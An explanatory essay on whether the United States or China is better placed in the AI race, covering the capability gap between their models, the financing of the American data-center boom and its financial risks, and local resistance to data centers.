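# Whether the United States or China is better placed to win the AI race: capital, industrial policy, talent and public support

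## What winning the AI race would mean, and who is ahead now

The AI race is the contest between the United States and China for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in these two countries make most of the frontier models (the most capable general AI models of the day), and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. People disagree about what would count as winning and how large the American lead is.

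The best-known American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta. In China, two large internet companies, Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao), compete with younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). DeepSeek brought the rivalry wide attention in January 2025, when its R1 model, cheaper than similar American ones, upended stock markets around the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

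All these firms depend on compute, the processing power needed to train models and run them for users. Most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers, buildings full of servers that use large amounts of electricity. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips. The United States uses export controls to restrict which of these chips, and which chipmaking machines, China may buy. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl of Stanford University estimates that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about ten percent.

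A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), David Edelman of MIT compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what most open-weight developers share, because they keep back the training data and code that a fully open-source release would include (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

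Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces Washington's fear of losing to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The Biden administration introduced broad export controls in October 2022, partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Some officials believed that the first country to build it would gain an irreversible lead. The Trump administration is divided on whether AGI is near, but its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, argues in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that technology is now the central front of the rivalry. Chinese leaders speak more of self-reliance and security. In September 2026 the state security minister,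 Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as examples of what AI can do for hackers.

### Three meanings of winning

In Washington and Silicon Valley, winning the AI race most often means having the best model, and above all reaching AGI before China does. The reasoning is that AGI would speed up its owner's research, economy and weapons so much that the runner-up could never recover, which strategists call decisive strategic advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this, arguing that AI has no single threshold that confers such power, that rivals copy what they see, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States is ahead by some months.

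A country could also win by gaining the most from deployment, the use of AI in ordinary work, products and services. Edelman thinks this matters more than who reaches the frontier first, because even a model that scores highest on every standard test does little for an economy if companies cannot use it or will not pay for it. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China may be years ahead in deployment, citing its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

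The last meaning of winning is supplying the AI that everyone else uses. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, including its chips and software. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused Beijing of wanting the same for China and described free Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The committees cite Huawei as a precedent. Its cheap telecom equipment spread through small American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

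Who leads in supply depends on what one counts. American firms dominate in chips, but Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily. That is less than 3 trillion a day, whereas OpenAI alone was selling developers some 20 trillion a day at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), so OpenRouter's ranking covers only a small part of the market. However, the same paper reports that Fireworks, a single company that hosts open models, now processes over 40 trillion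 a day. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, argues in *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) that American companies are racing towards AGI, while Chinese companies are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more out of limited compute. Adoption means giving models away so that developers everywhere build on them, then charging for services around them. Physical integration covers cars, phones and embodied AI, the industry's term for robots, self-driving vehicles and other systems that act in the physical world.

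Chan gives two causes. Export controls and thinner finances make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to match American ones chip for chip. Beijing also steers them, notably through AI Plus, a 2025 national programme for putting AI into industry, science and public services. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, who does talk about AGI. Efficiency is an odd item in the list, since it is more a way of reaching the other goals on a small budget than a goal in itself. In the June podcast Chan gave a simpler division. Chan expects the United States to innovate faster in software, where it has far more compute for experiments and businesses used to paying for licences, and China to innovate faster in physical AI, where it has the parts suppliers and the factories.

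Kahl and Mitre divide the contest further in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counting five races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations.

### The two cases, as one analyst sees them

Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book on China's drive to build, has held both views on which country is better placed. His essay *America and China*, published on November 12, 2026 in Freedom Frequency, a Hoover Institution publication, contrasts an American "lawyerly society" with a Chinese "engineering state".

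Wang used to think that China, the engineering state, was better placed in the long run. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none, so its data centers need never run short of power. China also has more researchers and has pushed AI into manufacturing. American labs have frightened their own public with talk of mass unemployment and human extinction, which China has avoided, and optimism about AI is more than twice as common in China. Some Chinese researchers also believe that combining models with robots is a better way to reach general intelligence than improving models alone, and Wang says this strategy might work. On this view, China's one large obstacle was compute, and if it overcame that, it would have almost every other advantage.

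Wang now leans towards the United States. It has about seven times as much compute as China, the gap is still widening, and Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese labs scramble to rent or smuggle Nvidia's chips while Beijing presses them to buy domestic ones. Their founders remember what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. China's economy is weak, with high unemployment and low consumption, and its main share index had fallen 12 percent since January while American shares had risen by around 10 percent. American labs earn far more revenue, which lets them hire talented engineers from everywhere, including China. The United States has a dozen companies worth over a trillion dollars and China has none. But Wang thinks Americans must settle their fears about AI to pull ahead.

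Wang's earlier view already depended on a condition about compute. The biggest change is in the estimate of how long that condition will take to be met.

### How far apart the models are

Wang puts the American labs six to nine months ahead. Other estimates from 2026 range from two to eight months. The most quoted figure is a percentage from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The report takes it from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap between open and closed models on an all-round index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, measures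 the gap in hacking and computer security. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, run their own tests.

| Source | What it compares | Date (2026) | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Best American and best Chinese model, by votes on Arena | March | 39 points, or 2.7% |
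| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, nine benchmarks | April | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber tests | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber index | October | 6 to 7 months |
| China Daily, quoting Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University | Chinese and American large models, a personal judgement | October | 2 to 3 months |
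| Wang | Chinese and American labs, a personal judgement | November | 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, all-round index | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight and best closed models, all-round index | December 3 | 93 days |

American or closed models lead in every row. The rows disagree on the margin for reasons that have little to do with anyone's mistakes.

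In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464. The 2.7 percent gap is the least informative of these numbers because Arena rates models much as chess rates players, so only differences between scores matter. Subtracting 1,000 from both scores would not change any votes, but it would raise the gap to 8.4 percent. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The gap has narrowed since May 2023, when it was over 300 points by the figures in Fortune (2026) and voters would have preferred the leading model's answer about 85 times in 100. Stanford HAI adds that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

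Time lags are easier to interpret, but they grow each day until a better open model is released. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 64 days after a closed model reached the same score. By December 3 nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days though neither model had changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Kimi K3, the previous version, fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September.

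Raschka and the two cyber trackers also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the best Chinese model may be closed. Dola-Seed, a closed Chinese model, scored ten points above the leading open model on Arena in March. These lags can therefore overstate how far China is behind the frontier. They can also understate it, because they count only public releases and, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

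The choice of tests matters most, and the clearest evidence is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI fixed its own list of benchmarks in advance and included tests that developers could not have seen. It then estimated each AI model's capability from all the results, using a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the AI model's capability and the task's difficulty. That estimate put V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

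The extra six months come from tests whose questions are mostly or entirely unpublished. On a largely private set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46 percent, against 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent, against 60 and 78. On three sets of competition mathematics, by contrast, it scored 96 or 97 percent, ahead of Opus 4.6 on each. Public tests on which every model scores above 90 percent can no longer separate them, and the questions may have been in some models' training data. CAISI is a US government body, so its results call for some caution, though it did reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out errors in its set-up.

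A model's general ranking can be a poor guide to its hacking ability, which governments watch most closely. In the month that Kimi K3 ranked third overall, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in attack skills. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20. The gap may be closing. UK AISI had earlier measured it at six to ten months, but the House committees cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model builds attacks about as well as an American model from five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead.

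### What a single score hides

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives the United States an overall score of 68.1 and China 59.4, each a weighted total of scores on seven dimensions. Research and Industry count for 20 percent each, Technical Performance and Talent for 15 percent each, and AI for Science, Policy and Social Impact for 10 percent each.

The United States leads on six of the seven dimensions, though only barely on Talent (9.03 to 8.72) and AI for Science (7.15 to 6.91). China leads clearly, by 7.0 to 4.1, on Social Impact, which covers how widely people use and accept AI. The paper links China's score to mobile payments, smart cities and industrial robots. Social Impact is close to what deployment means, and it makes up a tenth of the total score. If its weight were raised to a third and the other six were reduced in proportion, China would win by 62.2 to 61.1. China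 takes the lead once the weight passes about 31 percent.

The data don't determine that weight. Someone who thinks deployment decides the race would consider a third low, and someone who expects AGI soon would put most of the weight on Technical Performance, where the American lead is wide. Several of the components are also debatable. The biggest American advantage, tied with Industry at 3.6 points, is in Policy. The stated reason is a more mature governance framework and a rapid increase in federal and state action on AI. Raw counts are also hard to weigh. China files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, as The Next Web (2026) reports from the Stanford survey, but neither figure measures how much a patent or a robot is worth compared with a better model.

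### Whether it is a race

Kahl argues that the AI race has no single finish line or winner. The two countries compete in models, computing infrastructure, technical standards and physical machines, and a lead in one does not carry over to the others. Kahl considers asymmetric bipolarity the most plausible outcome, with American firms keeping the lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, arguing that the race is not worth running.

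*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) criticizes talk of a race as self-reinforcing, because it is used to justify spending and restrictions that people then cite as proof of the race. The paper compares how officials and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on Nvidia chips built to reduced specifications so that they could be sold in China. American officials took R1's success as a sign that the export controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as a sign that the controls had failed and that Chinese firms should innovate on their own.

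Transformer describes the race as a lobbying argument. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times in support of requests ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and the country's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it. The lobbying argument could still be true even though it helps the people who make it, and Transformer grants that some of them are sincere. The omission of AGI is stronger evidence, but only against a race to AGI. The two countries could still be competing over deployment or supply.

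Despite these criticisms, both governments act as though the race were real. Washington restricts chip sales, and the House committees spent seven months examining why companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash adopt Chinese models. Beijing limits imports of Nvidia chips to protect its own chipmakers, and the State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Edelman, who also dislikes the word "race", thinks the idea mostly rationalises policy in the United States but is more deeply rooted in Chinese politics. Edelman suspects that American restrictions may have contributed to this by strengthening the camp in Beijing that wanted a fully domestic chip industry, but says "we may never know".

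## How American investors pay for AI, and what could stop them

The American lead in compute rests mostly on private money. Companies and investors pay for data centers and chips because they expect AI to earn the money back. The added compute yields better models and more capacity to sell, which raises revenue, and the hope of much more revenue attracts more investment. If investors lost that hope, the cycle could reverse, even while American models were still the best.

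### How the cycle works

Much of the money is profit from the older businesses of the four hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn it from advertising, online shopping, office software and ordinary cloud computing. For years these profits more than covered the cost of their data centers, but the surplus is shrinking. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips). In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in.

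The companies increasingly borrow to make up the difference, mainly by issuing bonds, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026).

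Bonds add to a company's visible debt. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or bond markets, offers a way to avoid this. In the arrangement BIS describes, investors set up a new company to own a data center. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, sometimes with guarantees. The new company borrows from private credit funds and other large investors. It repays them with the hyperscaler's rent, but most of the debt never appears on the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

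In the best-known case, Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of the $27 billion venture, and the bonds yielded 6.58 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas at $41 billion. Meta will invest a fifth of that, about $8 billion, and start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

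OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they depend heavily on selling shares. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). It gave up only about 5 percent of the company. At half the valuation, it would have had to sell twice as large a stake to raise the same amount, so a fall in share prices would make it more expensive for both companies to raise money.

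The labs then spend much of this money on renting compute, both to train their next models and to serve customers, from cloud companies that buy chips from Nvidia and other makers. A lab short of chips has to turn business away or rent at short notice, which costs more. These steps take time, so investors and lenders today rely mainly on forecasts. Compute that Meta starts paying for in 2029, for example, can't bring in revenue in 2026.

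### How much money, and what the comparisons leave out

In January 2026 the four hyperscalers planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year. By late October their plans totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald, with about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion from Meta. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion but blamed late deliveries of outside capacity, which suggests that a shortage of supply held it back more than a shortage of money.

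Chinese companies spend far less. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although about a third of that went outside its cloud business.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the most quoted comparison, putting private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures cover money that investors put into privately held companies. They exclude what large firms spend from their own funds, such as Amazon's and Alibaba's spending on data centers. They also exclude most of the Chinese state's support, including guidance funds, which put public money into favored industries to attract private money. Money raised on stock exchanges is left out too, and Chinese companies have raised a lot this way. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China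 AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 114 new listings in Hong Kong that raised $37 billion across all industries.

Corrections of this kind probably narrow the ratio but widen the gap in dollars. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, which alone would more than double the Chinese figure. But the four American hyperscalers spent about $114 billion in a single quarter of 2025, going by Fitzgerald's growth rate. Some of the money in the American total also circulates between the same companies. If a cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab spends the money on renting that company's servers, the sum may be counted as both private investment and capital expenditure.

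Company valuations also favor the United States. According to CSIS, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla and about 27 percent of Nvidia's value. CSIS links the low valuations to industrial policy. Subsidies bring many firms into the same industry, which cuts profits, and investors can't tell how long the support will last. Chinese firms therefore raise less money for each share they sell. They still have access to American finance, and CSIS cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu.

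### What the spending must earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue one year's spending requires. Take $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' plans for 2026, and assume the following:

- All of it is for AI.
- Servers and networking equipment take 65 percent and buildings take 35 percent, which is the split Alphabet reported for its own technical infrastructure in the third quarter.
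- Servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes in its accounts, and buildings last 20, which is within Alphabet's range of seven to 40.
- Electricity, staff, research and sales take half of all revenue, and the other half pays for the equipment.

Servers then cost $474.5 billion, or $79 billion a year over six years, and buildings cost $255.5 billion, or $13 billion a year over 20. Together that is $92 billion a year. Only half of revenue is available to cover it, so the companies need $184 billion a year in revenue to break even. Investors also want a return. On average, about half of the original outlay is tied up over the life of the assets, so a 10 percent return adds $36.5 billion a year to the cost.

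| Assumption | Yearly cost of the equipment | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers last six years, no return to investors | $92 billion | $184 billion |
| Servers last six years, 10 percent return | $128 billion | $257 billion |
| Servers last three years, no return to investors | $171 billion | $342 billion |
| Servers last three years, 10 percent return | $207 billion | $415 billion |

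OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Their total of $118 billion is 64 percent of the lowest figure in the table and 28 percent of the highest.

The comparison is unfair to the companies in some ways. It leaves out Google's and Microsoft's own AI sales and any extra advertising revenue AI brings Meta. But adding all the cloud companies' AI revenue would be wrong, since some of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic renting computing power. Amazon's capital expenditure also pays for things other than AI.

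In other ways the calculation is too favorable to them, because it covers only one year of building. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, that would require a further $252 billion of revenue a year before any return, by the same calculation. The total for both years' equipment would be $436 billion a year, about 3.7 times the two labs' current revenue.

Two more doublings of revenue would cover that, so the case for the spending depends on growth continuing for a few more years and on how long the servers stay useful. A six-year-old chip may still work but earn little if newer chips do the same job for much less. Meta expects to run its Muse model for less than a tenth of the current cost within a year. That helps Meta, but similar gains elsewhere would let competitors cut prices.

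### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts show

Anthropic's share sale required it to publish detailed accounts, which are the best evidence so far on whether selling AI models can be profitable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

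The loss has two main causes. Anthropic bought compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's preferred measure, which also excludes pay in shares, shows a margin of 15 percent, down from 19. That measure overstates profitability a little, because pay in shares costs the other shareholders by shrinking their stakes. Still, the accounts do not support the idea that a leading lab must lose heavily on everything it sells.

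The headline net loss of $23.3 billion is much less informative. Most of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become worth more, and the company must record the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger worry than its loss. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. Only $70 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion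 in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its share sale has since raised $81 billion. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments about three times over. But if the other $825 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $83 billion a year, more than a year's revenue at the current rate.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that pace. It is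 struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation.

Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting stall. OpenAI's revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and annualized revenue is an informal measure that extrapolates from a short period to a full year. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 is also specific to OpenAI. Forlini mentions that Google's newest model is gaining users, and customers who move from OpenAI to Google or Anthropic are still paying an American company. The switch matters much more to lenders who were counting on OpenAI's growth. On the day of the report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, fell 12 percent.

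### Whether the money could dry up

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on November 26, 2026, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and argues that it ties the financial system together so that trouble in one part is more likely to spread to others. The European Central Bank (ECB) had made similar points eight days earlier. The concerns are about hidden obligations, circular deals and an economy that has come to rely on the building boom.

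**Hidden obligations.** The Bank estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total over $4 trillion. The ECB counts more than $4 trillion in commitments alone, for a group of eight companies that includes Nvidia and Anthropic, and the US Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion at seven companies, as Lichtenberg reports. Alphabet's accounts show $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have yet to begin. These are promises to buy or rent over many years, and the totals may count the same capacity twice, once when a lab promises to rent it and again when the cloud company promises to buy the chips for it. But the companies must pay most of these obligations whether or not they find customers.

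The ECB compares this with the crisis of 2008. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back onto its balance sheet from vehicles it had set up to keep them off. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects something similar: the hidden debt would gradually appear on hyperscalers' balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings. This would probably happen more slowly than in 2007, because Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans that they had to keep renewing, whereas long leases support the data-center debt. However, the ECB notes that some AI loans outlast the equipment they paid for, which would leave borrowers owing money on chips that no longer bring in revenue.

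In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a lab that spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Real deals are more complicated, but Nvidia does own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, all of which need its chips. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, writes in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such deals make underlying demand hard to measure. They also spread losses. Alphabet and Amazon count gains on their Anthropic shares as income, so a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the reported profits of two of the companies funding the AI boom.

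Circular deals would be most dangerous if there were little real demand behind them. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter makes that hard to believe, at least for the industry as a whole. It is harder to say how much demand for any single company's chips or servers would survive if that company stopped investing in its customers.

American economic growth depends partly on AI investment. CSIS calculates that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That calculation overstates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary computers and software, much of the equipment is imported (imports subtract from GDP), and some of the money would have gone into other investments. The figure is also more than a year old. But the Bank of England also finds that AI investment has supported growth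 worldwide, and *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, attributes a substantial share of economic growth to it.

This dependence would make a halt more painful but not more likely. Once a halt began, though, a recession would cut the advertising and shopping profits that pay for many of the data centers.

Several things could stop investors from funding AI. In November, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named overvalued returns, late profits and weakening public trust as risks, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). High interest rates are another risk. Government bond yields are close to their highest in two decades in several rich countries, and the Bank of England thinks demand for AI capital may be pushing rates up, which would make the boom more expensive to finance.

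So far lenders have kept lending. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament that large bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs, but that euro-area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly, with only small and temporary effects on other companies. In January the BIS bulletin judged the risks to the economy and the financial system "moderate", provided AI firms met high earnings expectations. Hyperscalers have borrowed much more since then.

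In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value. The Bank of England found that the damage to other markets was limited, and Anthropic completed its $81 billion share sale that same week. Investors were able to take a large loss and still have money for AI, though a long slump would be a harder test.

Revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had $100 billion by July. Miller (2026) reports in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* that the cloud businesses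 have grown too. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

This record is good evidence that demand is real, but investors need enough demand to justify the price they have paid. OpenAI helped to beat the superforecasters' estimate but still missed its own target by a fifth. Anthropic's shares trade about 45 percent above their sale price, which values the company at roughly $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. To earn a twentieth of that value in yearly profit at a 25 percent margin, Anthropic would need about $435 billion of revenue a year, over six times what it has now. That could happen, since its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, but the shares could fall a long way even if growth stays very fast by normal standards.

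The labs and firms like CoreWeave depend much more on outside money than the four hyperscalers do, so a fall would get them into trouble sooner. Over the past year the hyperscalers together still covered their capital expenditure with their own cash. If lenders disappeared, they could in principle keep building at about that year's average pace, though not at a trillion dollars a year.

A market crash would slow the United States but would not immediately put China ahead, because existing chips would keep working even if they changed owners. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times China's compute. At that ratio, China would need almost three years to catch up if it doubled its compute every year and American compute stopped growing. A year or two of weak markets would therefore erase only part of the American lead, though a long slump could erase all of it, particularly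 if Chinese chipmakers used the time well.

### What 23 times the money bought

American AI models lead Chinese ones by some months. Stanford HAI's figures make American money look badly spent, because they show 23 times China's private investment but only a 2.7 percent lead on Arena. That percentage is an artifact of Arena's scale.

The investment ratio has a worse problem. It leaves out the money behind Dola-Seed, China's best model on Arena, because ByteDance can pay for its models from its apps' profits, which don't count as private investment. The American figure of $285.9 billion also includes money for many companies that don't make frontier models.

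Arena's March 2026 scores reflect compute that was already running, but much of what investors are paying for doesn't exist yet. Less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year. Any larger lead the new data centers produce would appear in later scores.

Even if the spending were measured perfectly, 23 times the money wouldn't produce 23 times the score, because models tend to improve by roughly equal steps each time their training compute is multiplied by the same factor. Each step therefore costs more than the last. Much of the money also buys capacity to serve customers, which doesn't affect scores. Anthropic could not have gone from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in quarterly revenue without much more compute, however good its models were.

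The criticism is partly right, because American spending has not kept Chinese firms more than months behind. This is partly because following costs less than leading. Chinese developers can use published methods and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each American model therefore has only a short time before a cheaper, nearly equal one appears. CSIS gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If many more customers decide that a model a few months behind is good enough, American investors will not get the revenue they are counting on, even if American models still score higher.

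So far the damage is modest. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the same period.

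## American resistance to data centers

To build a data center, a company needs money, land, a large supply of electricity and permission from local officials, and it usually expects a tax break. In 2026 many people living near proposed sites opposed construction, and data centers became an issue in the November midterm elections for Congress and many state offices. Some analysts think this opposition could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, even if it still has the money and engineers.

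### How local refusals could shrink the American lead

People who live next to a data center put up with the noise of its cooling fans and generators, lose open land, share their water supply with it and may pay more for electricity. The town gains property tax, unless it waived the tax to attract the developer. Few residents get jobs. *The Problem of Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that a facility can run with a few dozen employees and that crews who travel from project to project often take the well-paid construction work.

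If leading in AI makes the United States richer or safer, everyone benefits, including people in towns without data centers. A town therefore loses very little by turning a developer away, and every town can reason the same way. One refusal makes no visible difference to American compute, but hundreds could leave the country with far less of it than most voters would choose, even if nobody disliked AI or wanted China to win.

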